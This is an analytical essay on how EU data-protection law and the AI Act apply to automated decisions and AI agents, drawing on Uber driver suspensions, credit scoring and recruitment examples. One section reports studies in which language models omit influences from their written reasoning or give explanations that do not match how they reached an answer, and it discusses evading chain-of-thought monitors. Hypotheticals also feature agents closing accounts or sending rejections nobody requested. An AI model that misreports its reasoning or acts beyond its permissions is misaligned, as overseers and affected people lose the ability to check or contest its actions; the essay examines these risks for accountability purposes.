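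The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, holding that three of the four decisions were solely automated. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the fraud software applied dozens of rules and that internal protocols told the two employees to consider other facts as well. But Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced those three decisions, and the Court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or given them a chance to respond. Uber won against the fourth driver because it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

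WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the Court noted the lack of any examples or figures for drivers who had spoken to the team after a warning and a temporary block but before its final decision. BDK Advokati points out that Uber's own privacy notice gave the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making, while Uber was telling the courts that people made those decisions.

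The ruling weakens Uber's defence in the second row of the table, at least for these three drivers, because a person did look at their cases and the Court still found the review insufficient. It suggests that a company must be able to show what its reviewers contributed, and that an organisation chart and protocols are weak evidence of that. It does not prove that the risk team's other reviews were also insufficient.

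The three successful drivers also won a right to information about the decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on this and two related rulings of the same day, explains that the Court required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, and did not let them withhold everything as a trade secret. Metikoš criticises the Court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. A company that can show meaningful human involvement therefore avoids both the prohibition on such decisions and the duty to explain the algorithm, even if its decision rested mostly on the algorithm's output.

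The drivers won in court but did not get their explanation quickly. In October 2023, more than two and a half years after the first judgment, the District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

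### What a few days' suspension costs

Uber's suspensions easily meet the first condition for later review, an identifiable decision, because the software deactivated a particular driver's account at a particular time. They probably also meet the second, a record from which someone can give reasons. An employee can look up a rating and compare it with the threshold, or check a suspicious detour against the map. In the Amsterdam litigation, the drivers' difficulty was that Uber would not share its reasons, which a better record would not have solved.

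The third condition, that someone can still undo the effect, is harder to judge. Uber can restore a driver's access to the app in moments, but the driver has still lost the working days in between. The following figures are hypothetical.

A driver earns €140 a day after fuel and Uber's commission, and works every day of the week in question. On Friday morning the software suspends him for a detour that he took because the police had closed a road. He disputes the suspension the same day. An employee reads the file on Tuesday, sees the road closure and restores his account in time for Wednesday's shift. He has lost five working days:

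5 × €140 = €700

The review correctly lifted the suspension but did not return the €700. Uber could pay the driver that amount, but neither restoring his account nor a regulator's fine automatically compensates him. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation, according to Sterling.

Suppose an employee had checked each driver's file before the suspension, and each check took 15 minutes and cost the company €8. Checking 1,000 flagged drivers would cost €8,000. If 50 of them were flagged wrongly and each lost €700, their losses without the checks would total €35,000. If the employee caught every mistake, the checks would save more than they cost with as few as 12 wrong flags in 1,000. But the company pays for the checks and the drivers bear the losses, so a company that considers only its own costs may prefer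 to suspend first.

It can be reasonable to suspend a driver before an employee reviews his file. A dishonest driver can go on overcharging passengers while the file waits, and for more dangerous misconduct even an hour's delay could be too long. For detours, though, the company could refund the passenger or withhold the disputed part of the fare until the review, so the driver would risk a few euros instead of his whole income.

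### Set triggers and agents

The AP's reasoning also applies to an AI agent that suspends someone's account, because it depends on the lack of human involvement and the lost income, not on whether the software used a simple threshold or a language model. The case also shows that a temporary measure can break Article 22. Requiring human approval only for an agent's permanent actions therefore looks risky if the agent can also place temporary holds that stop somebody from working.

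But Uber's system was much more predictable than an agent. Uber had decided in advance which events would trigger a deactivation, so it could have told drivers about them, identified an exception and added human review at that one point in the process. The AP could assess the practice as a whole because the software applied the same triggers to everyone. An agent told to "reduce fraud" might suspend one driver, delay another's payment and warn a third, all on similar evidence. A regulator might then have to examine individual runs to find which involved a significant decision.

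A company can still restrict what such an agent can do. If the tool that deactivates accounts works only after an employee approves the request, the agent's reasons for making the request matter less. This would reproduce the human step that Verdier wanted, though the Court of Appeal's ruling implies that the employee must do more than click "approve". Requiring approval would not catch an agent that achieved nearly the same result another way, such as by leaving the account open but offering the driver no more trips.

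A separate collective action against Uber concerns decisions of roughly that kind. In an extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks Article 22 when its systems set drivers' pay and decide who is offered each trip. It says Uber trained these systems on drivers' personal data, so they do more than apply fixed triggers, but they are not agents that plan their own steps. Economists commissioned by the foundation provisionally estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

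If that estimate is right, the typical loss is many times larger than the €700 in the example above, but it is spread over thousands of trips. Each trip offer may be too minor to have a significant effect on its own. Gellert and colleagues report that in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected a similar argument about ride matching because the drivers had not adequately shown a significant effect. Unlike a driver who loses his account, one who receives slightly worse offers all year may never notice that there is a decision to contest.

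## Can an agent's actions be explained well enough to be contested?

People who learn of an automated decision can ask for an explanation before they challenge it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least if the decision falls under Article 22. Under Article 12(3), the controller has a month to answer, plus two more for complex requests. The phrase "logic involved" suits a credit score, which comes from a formula that somebody chose, better than it suits an agent's action, which may come from a loosely worded instruction, a language model and a dozen tool calls.

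### A refusal over €10 a month

The main ruling on this right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that a trade secret protected everything else.

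The agency lost in October 2019 but gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already explained enough. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna administrative court, which noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

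On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the process even if it is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, and the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real profiling differed from the information CK had received, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real result.

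The Court also held that if a controller thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian statutory rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the rule fixed the outcome in advance.

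The CJEU based its requirements for explanations on the right to contest a decision. People cannot argue effectively against a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the explanation has to be good enough for them to contest the decision. This standard is also useful for agents because it does not depend on the technology.

### Austria after the ruling

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably no longer be enough and that answers had to address the individual case.

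On 28 May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a different person's complaint from December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the credit agency had denied making automated decisions. The agency also claimed trade secrets but did not submit them for weighing, despite the court's repeated requests. It emerged only during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores that rated the complainant as very creditworthy. Almost six and a half years after the complaint, the court gave the agency four weeks to explain itself.

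Review can take far longer than the decision. In another Austrian case, a person applied to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft at 13:25 on 17 October 2023. The supplier's system sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a rejection at 13:30, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The rejection relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The data protection authority found the automated scoring unlawful almost two years later, in September 2025, and KSV1870 must now also explain its decisions comprehensibly, according to noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaint, in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870*.

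A more recent ruling, by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court on 11 June 2026, favoured the industry. The court held that the general economic statistics behind a credit score are not personal data, so people cannot obtain them through the ordinary right to see their own data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* stresses that the court left open whether Article 15(1)(h) requires their disclosure. This could matter a good deal for agents, because much of what an agent reads before it acts, such as a fraud policy or a web page, is not about the person concerned. That person may have to rely on Article 15(1)(h) to find out about it, and would have a weaker claim if a human had taken a meaningful part in the decision.

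### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies when a deployer, the party using an AI system under its own authority, bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and public benefits, as well as critical infrastructure, which Article 86 excludes. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

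Under *Article 86*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The request goes to the bank or employer, not to the company that developed the system. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so in practice it should matter most for decisions in which a human took part.

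How much influence the system must have had is open to argument. Recital 171 of the Act refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) favour a wider reading in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Their reading covers any use that could substantially influence the result. They point out that SCHUFA had already extended Article 22 to some decisions in which a human takes the final step, and that Article 86 would add very little under a narrower reading.

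Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of digital amendments, postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but it did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Recital 40 of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and missing national authorities as the reasons for the delay, and these have little to do with explaining a decision to the person it affects.

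It is less certain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until December 2027, and therefore nothing to explain. A refused customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the bank's reading would make the August 2026 date pointless. The customer's argument seems somewhat better, but relying on it would be unwise.

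In practice, people may also not know that they are subject to a high-risk system. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell them, but that duty has also been postponed. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the postponement, observe that people will often learn about the system only through this notice. They suggest that a deployer should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system, for example because most companies in the sector do.

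Many agents will fall outside Article 86. Annex III covers creditworthiness checks but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the customer whose bank account an agent closed over a motorcycle sale would probably have no claim under Article 86. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes recruitment agents as high-risk, but normally not customer-service agents unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions.

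### From one score to a chain of steps

A credit agency applies the same method to everyone and can prepare most of its explanation in advance. An agent given a goal chooses its steps as it goes, and may take different steps for two customers with the same complaint. University of Exeter law professor Ana Beduschi says in the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* that the legal challenge is both to explain a single output and to understand and oversee "an evolving process of action, adaptation, and decision-making". She still thinks the GDPR is the right starting point.

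The phone operator's agent that refused a customer's claim over €140 in roaming charges and closed her account could have produced dozens of pages of logs, even in a short run. Sending her all of them would be no better than sending CK a formula, because the Court also ruled out step-by-step descriptions. Somebody has to pick out the steps that mattered. If the operator leaves this to another language model, that model may introduce errors into the summary.

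The information the agent relied on may also have changed by the time she asks. The scoring company returned a fraud risk of 91 out of 100 on the day, but the same query a month later might return 35, because the company has received new data or updated its model. An employee who repeats the query would then find no reason for the closure. The operator can explain what happened only if it stored the answer the agent received.

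An agent's actions are harder to explain when they depend on other companies' agents. If the scoring company uses an agent, the operator sees the number 91 and perhaps a sentence of justification, and can't check either. If the score counts as an automated decision, the customer can ask the scoring company for a separate explanation. But she would have to know that the company exists, and the two explanations might not match.

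An agent's memory can cause problems long after the original event. Suppose the customer complained in March that somebody else's calls had appeared on her account, and the agent saved a note reading "often disputes bills". In November the agent reads the note and treats it as a warning sign, but nothing in the November correspondence would reveal this. The University of Exeter also reports Beduschi's concern that personal data become hard to erase once they have influenced an agent's later behaviour.

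An agent's behaviour may change over time in ways that no single note explains. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes untraceably after deployment cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. The conclusion is strong and concerns duties that do not apply yet, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a company cannot explain a procedure "actually applied" if it does not know how the procedure has changed.

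### What a person needs to know to object

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things. A company can state the rule it applied, such as "we close accounts with a fraud score above 80". It can reconstruct events, for example, that the agent read the email, requested a score, received 91 and closed the account. Or it can try to identify the computations in the model that made the agent close the account rather than block it temporarily.

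Most people who contest a decision need to know which rule was applied and to what events. The nurse in the loan example got her refusal overturned because she learned that the lender had mistaken parental leave for job loss. The driver suspended for a detour needed to know which trip it was. An explanation of the model's internal workings would not have helped either of them, and a reviewer could correct both mistakes without one. The Court's requirements in CK's case similarly concern the data used, the principles applied, and what would have changed the result.

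The rule may be missing, though, if the agent had only a general instruction, such as "Resolve billing disputes and prevent fraud." That does not explain why the customer lost her number when another customer received a warning. The operator could later write a rule that fits the outcome, but that would be a justification, and the Court asked for what the controller actually applied. The only apparent source for the reason is then the text the model produced before or after it acted.

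The internal causes of an agent's action can also matter if someone suspects discrimination or the use of health data. A log can show that the model received the customer's sentence about her hospital stay, but not whether that sentence led the agent to treat her worse.

### Can a company rely on the model's own reasons?

Many agents write out some reasoning before they act, which could serve as an explanation, but it can omit what influenced the output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's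 reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the possible objection that planted hints are artificial. It asked models ordinary comparison questions in both directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it favoured "yes" and chose facts to support that answer. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the two ends of the range.

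The same Claude model did very well on one test and badly on the other. Consistent answers don't prove that a model's explanations mention everything that influenced those answers. The experiment with hints is closer to the real worry for the phone customer, which is that the explanation leaves out something in the file that affected the outcome.

Explanations that a model gives afterwards may be even less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. Its explanation of how it got the correct answer, 95, was the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. A company that later asks its agent why it closed an account may also get a plausible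 explanation that doesn't match how the agent reached the decision.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, however, argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can easily leave a simple influence out of its written reasoning, but has to write out the steps it needs for a hard task. When they made tasks difficult enough to require written steps, the relevant reasoning generally appeared in the text. An agent that reconciles four months of invoices may therefore leave a fairly trustworthy record of its reasoning. The record is less trustworthy when an agent closes an account because a score looks high, since that decision takes hardly any reasoning.

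All the models in these experiments are well over a year old, and none of the results gives an error rate for agents now in use. But the results do show that a model's stated reasons can't be treated as proof of what happened. CK received an explanation that contradicted the actual profiling, and it took a court to notice. A language model could also give an explanation that contradicts what it did, and that explanation could be much better written.

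### Running the case again

A company can learn more by testing the agent than by asking it to explain its actions. Suppose the phone operator has stored everything the agent received. The operator disconnects the agent's tools so that its actions have no real effects, then runs the final step 100 times for each version of the file. These results are invented.

| Version of the file | Runs in which the agent closes the account |
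|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Fraud score changed from 91 to 40 | 4 |
| Sentence about the hospital removed | 89 |
| Memory note "often disputes bills" removed | 52 |

The score made most of the difference, and the hospital stay apparently made none. The old note mattered a good deal, which the customer could not have guessed and can now dispute. The Court suggested a similar explanation for CK, one that shows how different data would have changed the result. Producing this kind of explanation requires no access to the model's inner workings.

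The first row also lets her argue that the decision was partly chance, because the agent left the account open in 10 of 100 runs on identical facts. A credit formula would have produced the same score every time.

Such tests can reveal a tendency, but they can't establish why the agent acted as it did on a particular occasion. They detect only the influences that somebody thinks to remove, so they may miss two facts that look harmless but matter in combination. The operator also needs the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. If the influence came from an earlier step, such as the agent's choice of which records to look up, rerunning only the final step will miss it.

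### What the record has to contain

Both the reconstruction and the tests depend on what the company kept. For the phone operator, a usable record would look roughly like this.

| What to keep | In this case | What the customer could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions in force | The agent may close accounts to prevent fraud | Whether the operator's own policy covered her |
| Model version and settings | The version running that day | Whether a later test is a fair comparison |
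| Inputs, as the agent received them | Her email, her call records, the score of 91 and its source | A wrong or outdated fact |
| Memory entries the agent read | The note from March | Where the note came from and whether it is true |
| Messages from other agents | Any reasons the scoring company's agent gave | An error that started at another company |
| Each action, with its time and result | Refusal, email, closure | The order of events, or an action that ran twice |
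| Human involvement | None | Whether anybody considered her case |

The model's written reasoning also belongs in the record, as long as the company labels it as model-generated text. Even if the reasoning is incomplete, a reviewer can find something in it worth checking.

A record this full also creates privacy risks. It would mention the customer's hospital stay and include her former husband's email address, making it more useful to a thief than the data in the billing system. The GDPR requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Restricting access and setting a deletion date would help, but a short retention period favours the company if the customer is slow to complain. If the record includes other people's data, the authority or court may also have to decide how much of it she can see, as in CK's case.

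Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. These purposes concern product safety and do not include giving reasons to an individual. The Act sets minimum log contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric identification systems. The provider of a recruitment agent could probably comply with a log that shows when the agent rejected an applicant but does not preserve the web page the agent relied on.

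Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. Nannini and colleagues identify two European drafts that deal with logging, but most of the draft standards were still confidential when they wrote in April 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Article 12 is also among the postponed rules, which apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even then, an agent that handles phone bills or looks for financial fraud would normally fall outside these rules, so its operator would have to work out from the GDPR what to record.

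Once the duty applies, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. A dispute over an explanation can last much longer than six months. CK was still trying to get hers more than five years after the agency had lost in court.

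## Does the AI Act require human control before an agent acts?

Records and explanations help people after an agent has acted, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, but Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it. The article will not apply until December 2027.

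### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* of the AI Act places the main duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

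Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a supermarket chain has 20 vacancies and 600 applicants. A personnel manager oversees its recruitment agent, which has already ranked the applicants. At 02:00 the agent starts rejecting 540 of them by email, one per second, and it finishes at 02:09.

Under point (a), she must be able to understand the agent's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. She should know, for instance, if it tends to misread foreign qualifications. But she can't check the rejections as they go out, because reading 540 applications at 30 seconds each would take four and a half hours. She could realistically monitor only overall figures, perhaps with an alert if the agent rejects an unusual share of applicants over 50.

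Point (b) requires that the manager be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest standard, because someone can know about the bias and still accept nearly every recommendation.

Point (c) requires that she be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant 62 points, she needs to know whether the score predicts job performance or only measures how closely the CV matches the advertisement.

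Under point (d), she must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A ranking is easier to reverse than an action, because she can move an applicant back up the list but cannot recall an email that the applicant has read.

Point (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. If she presses it at 02:03, the agent has sent 180 rejections and the other 360 stay unsent. She can write to the 180 applicants and put them back on the list because the jobs are still open. A safe state is harder to define for a lending agent stopped after signing a loan agreement but before paying out the money.

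None of the five points requires the manager to do anything before the emails go out, or to watch as they are sent. The provider could argue that a review each morning is proportionate, because the company can still correct a wrong rejection while the jobs are open.

### The exception for biometric identification

Article 14(5) requires human checks before action, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to recognise people it has banned, and connects it to an agent that controls the gates. When the system matches a man to the list, the agent may not operate his gate in response until two employees have separately confirmed that he is the banned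 person.

The employees confirm only who he is. Article 14(5) does not require them to approve what the agent does next, such as refusing him entry, cancelling his season ticket or reporting him to other stadiums. The two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The drafters required human confirmation before an action for biometric identification, so its absence from the rest of Article 14 looks deliberate. Nannini and colleagues read the Act similarly. They say that, outside biometric identification, the need for prior approval depends on the provider's risk assessment. If an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and the provider must add real-time controls, such as confirmation prompts, an undo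 function where feasible, and limits on what the agent may do alone.

Article 14 can therefore lead to prior checks, but it may not. The provider is the first to judge how much risk remains, and it wants to sell an agent that rarely stops to ask for approval. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

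### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the supermarket chain. The chain must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system based on those instructions and suspend its use if serious risks arise. It must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

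Providers have to design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have no clear duty to put those measures into practice. They describe the monitoring duty as passive observation, and doubt that the general duty to follow instructions extends to setting up complex oversight.

This criticism probably underestimates the instructions. Article 13 requires them to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions for the recruitment agent require a recruiter to approve every rejection, a chain that lets the agent send rejections without approval is not following the instructions. The criticism is more convincing if the instructions are vague. A chain told to "ensure appropriate human review" could claim to comply by having somebody glance at a dashboard each morning.

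A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty, and also protect the overseer, by building the approval step into the software. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that human overseers may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The personnel manager would be in that position if her employer held her responsible for 540 rejections that went out in nine minutes.

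People who use an agent for private purposes have none of these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. Article 14 applies to an agent only if it is a high-risk system, which depends mainly on its intended purpose. One group of high-risk systems covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

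This classification does not depend on whether anyone can undo an agent's actions. A coding agent with permission to delete a company's live database is normally not high-risk, and neither is the phone operator's agent that disconnected a customer. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider reversibility, among other factors, when it adds uses to Annex III, but a provider does not apply that factor to its own product.

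Agents outside the high-risk categories must still comply with other parts of the Act. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. These rules don't require anyone to supervise what the agent does.

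The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how to classify Annex III systems. They are not binding, but two of their points matter greatly for agents.

Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter carefully reviews every rejection, the supermarket chain probably avoids Article 22, but its agent remains high-risk under the AI Act.

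The guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence an individual decision, and they explicitly include agents that coordinate through linked actions. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into five smaller agents that are each harmless on their own.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's page *Employment* uses worked examples to show which systems the Commission considers exempt.

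| Task | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank job applicants for a recruiter, who can overrule the ranking | Yes | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Schedule interviews | No | It is a narrow procedural task |
| Send emails acknowledging applications | No | They do not affect anyone's chances |
| Suspend a tutor's account after three weeks of low scores | Yes | The tutor can no longer accept lessons |
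| Adjust each driver's pay according to ratings and speed | Yes | Pay is part of the work relationship |
| Suggest flights and hotels for business trips | No | It does not affect anyone's employment |

The tutoring example closely resembles the low-rating suspensions in the Uber case. The system automatically suspends a tutor for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and permanent deactivation follows if the ratings do not recover. Such a system would have to meet Article 14, which could allow it to suspend the tutor and have an employee reverse the suspension later. The older rule in Article 22 is stricter on this point, and meeting Article 14 would not necessarily have satisfied the Dutch regulator, which wanted a person to look at each case first.

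### A recruiter, a lender and an office assistant

The supermarket's recruitment agent is high-risk because it ranks and rejects applicants. It would still be high-risk if it also scheduled interviews, since the Commission assesses the whole configuration. A separate scheduling agent with no influence on who gets an interview would be exempt.

For a credit agent, the answer depends on who is borrowing. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, so an agent that decides on the nurse's €6,000 car loan is high-risk, while one that assesses only companies is not. According to the draft guidelines, an agent for company loans is still not high-risk if it also checks the owner backing the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. If a bank uses the same agent for consumers and companies, the agent is high-risk.

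Article 14 would still let the agent refuse the nurse's application, or approve it and pay out the money, without human approval. Her right to a human assessment comes from the Consumer Credit Directive and the GDPR. Article 14 normally doesn't cover the bank's agent that closed an account on suspicion of fraud, because Annex III excludes financial fraud detection. The law firm William Fry notes that the life and health insurance categories have no equivalent exclusion.

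The office assistant is the hardest of the three. Suppose a company buys an agent to handle email, calendars and documents, and a manager then asks it to pick the best 10 of 80 applicants for a job. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends first on how the provider presented the product. If the provider advertised an assistant for any kind of office work and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The assistant would then have been high-risk before the manager made the request. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's advertising showed the assistant sorting CVs.

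This could affect many products, because providers often advertise how much their general agents can do. In April 2026, a month before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues linked personal assistants to transparency and data protection rules but not to the high-risk category. But they warned providers of general platforms to either restrict high-risk uses by both contractual and technical means or design for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply.

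Now suppose the provider did exclude recruitment clearly and consistently. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The manager's request might therefore make her employer responsible for risk management, technical documentation and the design of human oversight. It seems harsh to impose all these duties because of a one-sentence request, and it is not clear that a single request changes the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

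The employer may also get little help from the original provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to cooperate with a company that becomes the new provider, including by sharing documentation and known failure modes. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An original provider that excludes recruitment can therefore avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

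The assistant might also start doing recruitment work without being asked. If a manager tells it to "clear my inbox", it could find 80 applications, judge most of them weak and send refusals. The provider excluded this use and the manager never requested it, so it is hard to say who changed the purpose. The guidelines' approach depends on what providers write about their products, and Article 25 depends on what other companies do with them. Neither is designed for a change of purpose that comes from the agent's own plan. The simplest precaution is a technical limit that lets the assistant draft emails but not send them, so that it cannot reject anyone by itself.

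### Dates, guidance and standards

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Articles 14 and 26, among other rules. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Both articles will apply to the recruitment and credit agents from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

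Some older systems may be exempt for longer. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The May draft of the guidelines still gives 2 August 2026 as that date, but the amendments were not yet final when the Commission published it. The exemption may be of limited use for agents, because replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

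The Commission has published little about how to oversee an agent. It describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage" and says the AI Office will consider strategies to address their risks if necessary. The office has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

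On 16 November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisory groups issued a joint statement, listed in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they recommend stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. If the EU followed this advice, an agent that deletes databases or makes payments could face stricter rules even if it isn't used for recruitment or credit. The advice does not itself change the law.

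Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14's general wording into specific requirements, and a provider that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. The unfinished standards include the one for human oversight, which also covers logging and transparency.

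A separate international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, may not help much either. Nannini and colleagues note that it offers guidance without binding requirements and assumes a system that presents individual outputs to a human reviewer. The supermarket's manager, with 540 emails going out in nine minutes, would not be reviewing them individually.

### Does the Act suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents break: that people can define a system's boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers have clearly separate roles. An agent may acquire new tools and change its approach as it works, and it may depend on a model from one company, software from another and instructions from a third.

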